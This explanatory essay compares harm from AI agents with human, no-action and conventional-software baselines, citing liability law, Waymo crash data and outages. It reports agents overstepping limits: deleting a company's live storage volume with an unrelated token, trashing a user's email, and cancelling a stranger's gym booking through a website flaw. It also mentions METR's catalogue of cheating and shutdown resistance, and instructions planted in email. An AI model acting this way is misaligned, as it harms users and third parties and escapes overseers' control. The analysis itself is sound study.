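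If the owner can restore the messages in an hour, the limit rises to 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. This may apply to Yue's case, because the agent was working on a Gmail account and its comment referred to trashing the mail. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the lasting harm could have been small.

Yue's weeks of success with the toy inbox provide almost no information about p, because the hazard was an inbox large enough to trigger compaction and the toy inbox was too small. The denominator of the harm rate for large inboxes should exclude those sessions, just as the denominator for attacks on real companies should exclude runs without an open connection.

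Inaction also causes harm, which is easy to overlook because it is seldom recorded as an incident with a date. A server that nobody updates, for example, remains open to attack. The amount of harm depends on how long nothing is done. Leaving an inbox unsorted for a week does almost no harm, while keeping unused disks for five years would cost the company in the table $300,000. A no-action baseline therefore needs a realistic end date, since somebody would usually have done the job eventually.

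The comparison also has to cover the whole task, not only the step that went wrong, because leaving out the harmful step always prevents the harm. Someone who compares the PocketOS deletion with a case in which the agent did everything except send the delete command will attribute the entire loss to the agent, and would do the same with an engineer who had sent it. Comparing only that step helps to establish what caused the event, but not whether PocketOS should have given an agent the job.

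Benefits are also harder to weigh when they go to someone other than the person harmed. Yue stood to gain from a tidy inbox and bore the loss herself, so setting one against the other is reasonable. In August 2026 Willison quoted another OpenClaw agent, which was trying to book its user into a gym in Australia. It had discovered that the gym's website let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and reported that its user had moved up from fourth to third. Compared with no action, the user gained a place and a stranger lost one. Adding the two gives roughly zero, which hides the stranger's loss. When harm falls on outsiders, the calculation should list each group's gains and losses separately.

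### How people assign cause and blame

People usually judge an incident by intuition rather than calculation, and those intuitions can decide who gets the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that tested these intuitions with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after some involvement by a user called Henry Brown, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the harm. Participants also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party's contribution.

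In the basic story, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to rob the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI at 80 for causing the loss and Brown at 42.

A second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who made the decision. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, his rating for cause rose to 82 and the AI's was 62. The gap in blame was larger, at 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI. Participants thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without Brown as without the AI, with ratings of 24 and 22. They did not base blame on what would otherwise have happened, which is some evidence that people ordinarily also separate that question from who should answer for the harm.

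The third experiment comes closest to comparing an agent with a human operator. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people for a version with the roles swapped, in which an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the bank. The human hacker scored about 92 for cause and 94 for blame, whereas the AI that made the same choice in the second experiment scored 80 and 74. People therefore blamed the AI less than a human for the same act, although it still received a large share of the blame in its own scenario. The public may not judge a company's agents more harshly than its staff, at least for deliberate theft.

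A fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause. Their ratings of the user fell, and fell significantly when the AI had chosen the hacking. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. They recruited 160 people and analysed 80 in each version of the story. These were the average ratings:

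| Party | Cause, user ordered the hacking | Blame, user ordered the hacking | Cause, AI chose the hacking | Blame, AI chose the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 88.7 | 92.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| Language model | 51.8 | 48.1 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Agentic tool | 56.7 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 79.3 |

When the AI model chose to hack, participants assigned significantly more cause and blame to the tool than to the model, even though the model had planned the theft and directed the tool step by step. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat would probably start with the model, since the tool carries out bad orders as well as good ones. Carro and Lagnado connect the result with earlier findings that people single out whoever acts last before the harm, provided the parties are of the same kind.

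The description of the AI also changed how participants judged the user. In both versions the user only asked for money, but the user scored 51 for cause when the story presented the AI as one system and 25 when it split the AI in two. A company could presumably make its own part in an incident look smaller by describing its agent as a collection of components.

Participants were judging a fictional bank robbery, and they might think differently about an agent that deletes a storage volume while trying to be helpful. The experiments suggest that the public will confidently assign cause and blame without knowing the harm rate for people doing similar work. None of the stories included that rate, so the experiments cannot show how it would have affected the ratings.

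### The comparisons built into law

Courts also use baselines, though mostly to set a standard rather than to estimate what would have happened. In a claim for *negligence*, the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, someone who takes ordinary care in the same circumstances. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the state's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". This baseline is a careful person, who may be more careful than the engineers a company actually employs.

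An agent cannot be a defendant, so the comparison applies to the people and companies around it. The court would ask whether a reasonable company would have given an agent the power to delete live data without a confirmation step, not directly whether a reasonable engineer would have deleted the volume at 10:00. Evidence that careful engineers often make the same deletion could help the company by suggesting that it had no reason to expect worse from an agent. The same evidence could also hurt the company, because if it knew its engineers kept deleting live data, it had good reason to add a confirmation step.

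*Product liability* concerns defects in a product, and the comparison it uses is closer to a software baseline. Many American courts require a plaintiff who challenges a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The alternative is typically the same product with a change, such as a saw with a guard. In the PocketOS case, an obvious alternative is a version of Railway's API that lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway already offered this in its dashboard, so it would have struggled to argue that such a design was impossible. A court might not reach that question, however. Haykel notes that American jurisdictions have usually classed standalone software as a service, which puts it outside these rules.

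The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, explicitly counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers only products that first reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

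Under the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test differs from all three baselines. An agent that deletes less data than engineers do could still be defective if the public is entitled to expect better of it. The existence of a better product does not by itself make an agent defective, so a claimant cannot win just by pointing to a safer script. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

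The directive also lets claimants prove less about a system they cannot inspect. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused the damage. One example in the preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A claimant might therefore succeed without the logs and repeated runs that an investigator would want, although the manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

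Few of the incidents described so far would qualify, even if they happened again under the new rules. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers the destruction of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. That excludes PocketOS's bookings and Mastiff's television season. Yue's private email meets the condition on data, but the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude OpenClaw. A company selling a similar assistant to European consumers would not have that exemption. It could still argue for lower damages if the customer was partly at fault, for instance by moving from a toy inbox to a real one without a backup. It could not reduce them on the grounds that a third party, such as an attacker who planted instructions in an email, contributed to the damage.

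Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and not all looked ready. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws and eight other countries as having published bills. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government expected to meet the deadline. Claims based on carelessness will still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

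California has passed a much narrower rule. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company whose agent deletes a customer's data, for example, can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent did it on its own.

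The law may have little immediate effect. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and noted that plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out useful evidence about what an AI system had done. The enacted section addresses this by expressly allowing evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The company in the opening example could therefore still tell a Californian court about the engineer who was about to press Enter at 10:05, and the court would decide how much that mattered.

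## Comparing the agent with a human operator

Long before companies used agents, accident investigators asked whether someone else in the same position as a pilot or plant operator who made an error would have made it too. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits this *substitution test* to Neil Johnston and recommends it as a guard against unfair blame. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, who sees events as they looked at the time. Johnston thought that if the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blaming the individual would only obscure the faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same error.

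In Reason's flow chart for judging unsafe acts, the substitution test comes after questions about sabotage, drugs and deliberate rule-breaking. Someone who fails it is not necessarily negligent, because their employer may have trained them badly or picked the wrong person for the job. Similarly, a company may be at fault if it gives an agent work that the agent is unsuited to.

Testing whether a replacement would have acted differently gives only a yes or no, but a human baseline needs a frequency. Suppose an agent always deletes a volume in a certain situation, and 30 out of 100 comparable engineers would too. The agent fails the test because a replacement would probably have acted differently. But if each deletion does the same damage, the human baseline is still 30% of the agent's expected harm. Almost any error would pass Reason's question to peers, because even an engineer who would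 make the error once in 1,000 tasks cannot be sure of avoiding it. For a comparison, it is more useful to ask how many out of 100 such people would have done the same.

### Putting an engineer in the agent's place

Applying the test to the PocketOS deletion requires deciding when the engineer takes over from the agent. To measure the effect of using an agent, the test should have the engineer take over at the start of the task, so that it covers the agent's choices to delete a volume and to use a token from an unrelated file. If engineers took over after the delete command was typed, and believed that it affected only the test environment, most might well press Enter, but the agent had already made both choices by then.

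The engineer should also know only what the agent could have known. Engineers who have read about the deletion will naturally say they would have checked the volume first. A fairer test would give other engineers the same login problem, mixed in with several harmless ones, without telling them that it had ended badly.

Finally, the comparison should let the engineer work as a person would. An engineer with a Railway account might delete the volume in the dashboard instead of searching for a token and using the API. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, so the same mistaken belief could have caused much less harm.

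The deletion at PocketOS does not establish how often engineers or the agent would delete a volume, so this example uses invented numbers to show how these steps produce a baseline. Of 100 engineers given the login problem, 10 decide to delete a volume, and 5 of those do not check what it is for. Of these 5, 3 use the dashboard and lose an hour before they undo the deletion, and 2 use the API and lose 48 hours. The engineers' expected harm is (3 × 1 + 2 × 48) ÷ 100, or 0.99 hours per task. If the agent would delete the volume through the API in 20 out of 100 attempts, its expected harm is 9.6 hours per task, an excess of about 8.6 hours over the engineers' baseline.

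### Which engineer, working under which conditions

An average engineer is one drawn at random from the people who do the job, including those who are tired, new or careless. This is the right baseline for a company that wants to know what will change if an agent replaces its current staff. A competent and careful engineer is a stricter baseline. According to Reason, British Airways used a similar standard for discipline, and considered punishing staff only for actions that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken.

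An expert is a stricter baseline still, but experts also make errors. Reason quotes a 1978 ruling by the English judge Lord Denning that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure could justify dismissal. Reason objects that every pilot and control-room operator will eventually fall short of that standard, so all of them would have to be dismissed. The same objection applies to comparing an agent with a senior engineer who never deletes the wrong thing. An expert baseline should use the rate at which experts actually cause harm.

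The conditions of the work matter as much as the person:

| Condition | What to match | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same request and the same hazard | If engineers get the riskier jobs, the agent looks safer than it is |
| Access | The same permissions and tools | A person with narrower permissions may be unable to cause the harm |
| Information | The same documents, messages and warnings | A person who knows the system may avoid a trap that the agent could not see |
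| Time pressure | The same deadline | A rushed person makes more errors than one with a free afternoon |
| Review | The same checks before an action takes effect | The result includes the effect of the checks |

Information is the hardest of these to match, because much of what engineers know is not written down. Someone who has worked at a company for five years may remember that a volume with a misleading name holds customer data. A comparison meant to isolate the agent's judgement should therefore use a competent newcomer who has the same documents as the agent. If the company is deciding whether to replace the experienced engineer, it should include that engineer's memory in the baseline, because it would lose that knowledge too.

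The agent and the human operator should have the same deadline, but each should work at its normal speed. A person may need two hours for work that an agent finishes in five minutes, and holding the person to five minutes would create an unrealistic baseline. An engineer might have second thoughts during the extra time, and that is one of the differences between them.

### The effect of review

Engineers rarely change important systems without someone else's approval, and AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the Kiro interruption. Comparing an unreviewed agent with engineers whose colleagues check their plans therefore combines the effect of replacing the engineer with the effect of removing review.

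Suppose that engineers working alone would delete a live environment in 5 of every 1,000 tasks, that the agent would do so in 4, and that a reviewer catches 80% of these bad plans. These invented figures give the following numbers of deletions per 1,000 tasks:

| Who does the work | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | 1 |
| Agent | 4 | 0.8 |

The agent without review deletes three more environments than the engineers with review. Dropping the review causes four more deletions, while replacing the engineers with the agent prevents one, because the agent makes slightly fewer errors than the engineers under the same conditions. The company would do best to use the agent and keep the reviewer.

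That recommendation depends on reviewers catching the agent's errors as often as they catch engineers' errors. If they caught only half of the agent's errors, the agent with review would delete two environments per 1,000 tasks, twice as many as the engineers. There is reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of the agent's errors than of engineers' errors. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If reviewers give up because an agent produces too much to read, a company deciding whether to deploy it should count the errors they miss as part of the agent's excess harm, because using the agent led to those misses.

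The comparison also has to specify what the reviewer sees. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that a user can approve dozens of single operations without approving the outcome they lead to. A colleague who reviews an engineer's whole plan provides a different kind of check from a user who approves an agent's commands one at a time. Calling both "human review" hides a difference that could easily change the harm rate.

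### What engineers have done with production access

Two outages in 2017 show the harm that people with access to live systems can do. GitLab, which hosts software projects, described the first in its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The standby copy of its main database had fallen behind, so engineers had to empty and refill it. The command for refilling it appeared to hang. It was waiting silently, which was normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made this clear.

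At about 11:30 p.m., after hours of dealing with a surge of load on the database, an engineer meant to empty the standby's data directory again but emptied the main database's directory by mistake. The two servers' names differed by one digit. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

The regular backups had been failing because they used the wrong version of a program, and the mail system had rejected the emails that should have warned GitLab. The engineers restored the site from a copy that one of them had happened to make for testing about six hours earlier. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimated that it had lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

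Four weeks later, an Amazon employee was investigating a slow billing process in S3, a storage service that much of the web relies on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the employee was authorized and following an established procedure, but entered part of a command incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, and the service took more than four hours to recover fully. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take capacity below a safe minimum.

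Neither company's account mentions a colleague who approved the command before it ran. Most of the remedies at both companies were changes to their systems. GitLab, for instance, planned to make it more obvious which server an engineer was using. Anyone applying the substitution test would probably excuse both employees, since most of their colleagues could have mistyped an entry or confused two similar servers late at night.

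Reason distinguishes slips, in which someone does something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which the action goes to plan but the plan is bad. The GitLab and Amazon employees made slips while carrying out reasonable plans. The agent at PocketOS made a mistake, because it deleted the volume it meant to delete.

The human baseline has to include all the harm that engineers would cause while doing the same tasks. Engineers may hardly ever delete a disk to fix a login problem, as an agent might, but they may mistype numbers that the agent would hardly ever get wrong. Counting only how often engineers would make the agent's error leaves out these slips, and so overstates the agent's excess harm.

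The two outages show that this baseline is above zero, but estimating it would require a count of the commands that engineers ran safely. Both outages happened nearly ten years ago, and the safeguards that companies have added since should have lowered the rate.

### Crash rates as a precedent

Driverless taxis are not LLM agents, but they do a job that people also do, on the same streets, so their failures can be compared with those of human drivers. American authorities estimate how far people drive, and Waymo, the largest driverless taxi operator in the United States, publishes the miles its cars cover without a human driver. Road-safety researchers can therefore take into account the miles driven without incident as well as the failures.

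The most careful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time.

The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was that operators of automated cars had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often do not report even crashes that cause injuries. They therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes, from Waymo and other operators, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They set aside 78% as too minor to report.

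Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compare them with human driving in the areas where it operates. The table gives both sets of results with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data.

| Source | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
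| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Crash with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |

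The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate. They are based on the crash counts implied by the published results, about 182 crashes with any injury and 3 with a serious injury or death, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

The two sources report nearly the same reduction in injuries, but their human baselines differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be riskier. Its own injury rate is also higher than the one Teoh and colleagues calculated, because it includes minor crashes that they left out. Combining Waymo's figure for its taxis with Teoh and colleagues' figure for human drivers would give a reduction of only 55%, while the opposite combination would give 93%. The reported reduction is credible because Waymo and Teoh's team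 each tried to define a crash in the same way for the taxis and human drivers.

An average can also hide differences between places. In Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than people did. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% above the human one. The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, far too few to support a conclusion. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

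A large reduction in injuries may not come entirely from better driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes of driverless cars from several operators that were serious enough to compare with police-reported crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. But about half of the driverless cars were empty, with nobody inside to injure. When they carried passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers.

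Whether to remove this effect depends on the purpose. A city that wants to predict injuries should include empty taxis, because they put fewer people at risk, along with any extra traffic they create. A researcher who wants to know whether the software drives better than a person should compare only occupied cars, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Similarly, an agent that works only on test systems would delete less customer data than engineers do, even if its judgement were no better.

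Jang also found that an operator's account can distort the comparison. An AI model classified the crashes from the operators' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact implied that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, and used the contact records instead for the main estimate of how often driverless cars run into the vehicle ahead.

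### How the reference driver changes the verdict

The average human driver is an undemanding standard. As Teoh and colleagues point out, human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

A stricter test compares Waymo only with people driving new cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

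A bigger change is to replace real drivers with a model of an attentive one. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), simulates a driver who is sober and already looking towards the danger when it appears. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the simulated driver can brake or swerve, and when it brakes it increases the force steadily up to a maximum.

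The driver's response time comes from data on people whose eyes were on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a straight-line formula:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. Lowering *a* makes the modelled driver react faster, much like picking a different percentile of the population. Waymo can therefore make the standard as strict as it likes, and a claim to have beaten an attentive driver means little unless the value of *a* is given.

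NIEON has no crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead uses it to judge particular situations, including one that became a public dispute. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in its preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child had come out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

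Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, instead considered a careful and competent human driver. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have adjusted to the confusion of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route, and so would never have needed to stop in a panic.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this choice. It uses a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared for every driver, which is hard braking on a dry road, and a modelled driver who approaches at 17 mph and hits the child at 14 mph. A driver who approached at the same speed but reacted a fifth of a second sooner would have hit the child at between 9 and 10 mph. A driver who approached at 12 mph with the modelled driver's reaction time would have stopped before reaching the child, provided that reaction time was at least a third of a second, as people's generally is.

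The car's impact speed was more than 8 mph lower than that of Waymo's modelled driver, but a driver who had slowed to 12 mph would have avoided the collision. Both results can be correct because the two drivers take over at different moments. Waymo's takes over when the child appears, at the speed the car had already chosen, while Koopman's takes over early enough to choose a different speed. The comparison at PocketOS also depends on when the engineer takes over, which could be at the login problem or when the delete command is ready to run.

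### Measuring agents and people on the same work

Comparisons of agents with programmers are harder to interpret because software work has no standard unit like the mile. Nolan reports several figures from companies that sell software tools. The code-review firm CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The security firm Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who did not.

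Both firms sell products that find such problems, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. If programmers gave AI different kinds of work than they did themselves, CodeRabbit's ratio would partly reflect the difference in tasks. Apiiro's ratio depends on how much code each group produced. If the developers with AI wrote four times as much, for instance, their rate per line would be only 2.5 times as high. Issues that reviewers find before release also have not yet harmed anybody.

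The skill of the person using the AI is another confounder. In a 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, senior engineers released nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. Nearly 30% of the seniors said that correcting the AI's output took up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of the juniors. This may be because seniors notice more of the errors. If so, the same agent's harm rate would depend on who supervised it, and researchers comparing harm rates should report who the supervisors were.

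Nolan also describes a study in which METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known programming test. This is evidence that passing the test does not make code acceptable. Reviewers reject plenty of human work too, so a comparison with people would require the same reviewers to judge human solutions to the same problems without knowing who wrote them.

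None of these figures measures how often agents and engineers delete live data when they have the same task and permissions. An experiment could measure this by giving both groups the same copies of a system, some of which contain a hazard, and counting the harmful actions. The engineers would have to believe the system was real, because people are presumably more careless with a copy they know is worthless.

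Comparisons of how easily agents and people are deceived also need matched conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clean record in 138 sessions with planted or untrusted instructions, but there is no human rate to compare it with. Showing office workers the same web pages would not provide a fair one, because some attacks reach only agents or only people. An attacker can hide an order in text that only the agent reads, or may fool a person by phoning them and pretending to be their manager. A better comparison would give attackers the same time and money for each target and let them choose the method. This would measure how often each target falls for attacks designed for it, which is closer to the risk that a company faces.

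Rule-breaking is also difficult to compare because the known cases are a selection. METR took 18 of the 44 incidents in its catalogue from its own tests. It had found more than 100 solutions in those tests that involved cheating, and it kept the ones that seemed most interesting. The catalogue has no matching set of incidents in which employees broke the rules.

### METR's use of human difficulty

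METR's scoring of the incidents in its catalogue includes a comparison with humans. METR grades each incident for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do. It first puts the incident into one of four tiers, according to how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 then sets the score within the tier by estimating how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing.

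This rule makes sense for METR, which wants to know how close agents are to being able to run copies of themselves without permission. An act that would challenge a skilled person is better evidence of that ability than one anybody could manage. But the rule assumes that what is hard for people is a good guide to what is dangerous in an agent, which is doubtful for some tasks. For example, a program can routinely search 10,000 files for a password in a few minutes, which no person could do. The score also depends on which human the grader imagines, because breaking into a server may take a specialist an hour and be impossible for an accountant.

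Difficulty is also a poor measure of harm. Deleting PocketOS's volume took one command, so a grader would probably consider it easy for a human. A clever way around a network restriction might score higher within the same tier but damage nothing.

The score also cannot replace the substitution test, because it measures whether a person could do what the agent did, not whether they would. Most engineers could easily open a colleague's file of passwords, so METR's rule would give that act a low score within its tier. But if very few engineers would do it, an agent that did it regularly would still far exceed the human baseline.

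## Comparing the agent with conventional software

Comparing an agent with conventional software is difficult because more than one program could serve as the baseline. Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's unused storage volumes and deletes one that holds live data. The agent could be compared with a script written for the same clean-up, an automated system that the company already allows to delete volumes, or the cloud provider's delete function, which the agent called.

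| Software baseline | What stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A script written for the same task | The task | The effect of a model choosing the steps during the job, instead of a programmer choosing them beforehand |
| An existing automated system with the same access | The power to change or delete live data | How the agent uses that power |
| The tool that the agent called | The command and its inputs | What the tool does with a command, as opposed to why the agent sent it |

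A script often needs fewer permissions than an agent, because its author knows in advance which operations it will perform. If the company would have given the script only those permissions, comparing its harm rate with the agent's also measures the effect of narrower access. Using an existing conventional system with the same access as the agent avoids this problem, but that system usually does a somewhat different job, so its harm rate is only a rough baseline for the agent's.

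The provider's delete function removes the same volume no matter who or what calls it. The same command therefore always does the same harm, and anything particular to the agent must come from its decision to send the command.

### A script and an agent on the same task

In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared a script with an agent on real work for a Brazilian breast specialist. Both had to fetch patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website and leave out duplicates and letters with similar names. Both used the same rules to filter scans by date and keyword. The script followed programmed steps through the website, while the agent, running Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, chose what to click. Each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

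Of 456 decisions about whether to download a document, the script got 5 wrong and the agent got 16 wrong. Judging by the published percentages, the script made 2 errors in one round and 3 in the other, while the agent made 12 in the first round and 4 in the second. The agent also took 13 times as long and cost 6 times as much per report.

All the script's errors were unwanted downloads, and Schulz and colleagues traced them to one cause. The website displays each report in a frame within the page, and the script sometimes chose the wrong frame or one that was still loading. The errors stopped after the developers corrected the rule for choosing a frame. Schulz and colleagues could not explain why the agent's results varied so much.

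The agent made 11 more wrong decisions than the script in 456. If the repaired script makes no other errors, the difference rises to 16, although the agent has not changed. Anyone who uses a script as the baseline should therefore specify which version. The repaired script is the right baseline for choosing what to run next year, and the original is the right one for judging a choice made before anyone had found the fault.

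The website kept the same layout throughout, which favoured the script. After a redesign, a script might stop with an error, which does little harm, or it might carry on and download the wrong documents. An agent might be able to navigate the new pages. The experiment tested neither a redesign nor a larger model, which would probably have made fewer errors.

### How conventional programs fail

A program applies its rule even in situations its author did not foresee, and does so again wherever the same conditions hold.

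The AWS outage of October 2025 began this way. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Computers find it through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon explains that a program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect, so that one can continue if another fails. On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

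1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. B took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. A reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that result was now out of date.
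4. B had finished its work and ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. A's plan was old enough, so B deleted it, although it was now in use.

The deletion left DynamoDB's main address with an empty DNS record, so nothing could connect through it. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Each rule made sense separately. Deleting old plans is harmless if none of them is in use, and the one-time check is enough if Enactors finish quickly. But the clean-up did not check whether anything still depended on the plan. The agent at PocketOS admitted that it also had not checked for dependencies before it deleted a volume.

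The record disappeared at 11:48 p.m. and engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m., but the event did not end until 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to re-establish so many connections at once that attempts expired before it could finish, and Amazon had no established procedure for this. Later in the morning, another automated system removed working equipment from service because new servers had not yet received their network settings. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the event disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

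A program can also make an error long after someone sets it up. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to create a *private cloud*, a group of servers reserved for one customer, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one field blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the system then defaulted to a fixed term of one year, which nobody knew at the time. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper, because it notified customers only of deletions they had requested.

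The UniSuper fund managed $135 billion for more than 600,000 members. It lost its services on 2 May 2024 and came back online on 15 May, according to TechSpot, which reported that the backups held with Google were also lost. Google contradicted this in its review, writing that backups in its own storage had survived and that these, along with other companies' backup software, helped the recovery. The accounts also differ on how far the deletion reached. In *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?*, Compton quotes a joint statement that describes the loss of copies in two geographies, whereas Google later described one private cloud across two zones of a single region. Google's review is more detailed, though the company had an interest in making the failure look small.

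The most expensive example is Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of the software's functions in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005 it moved the counter that the old function used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

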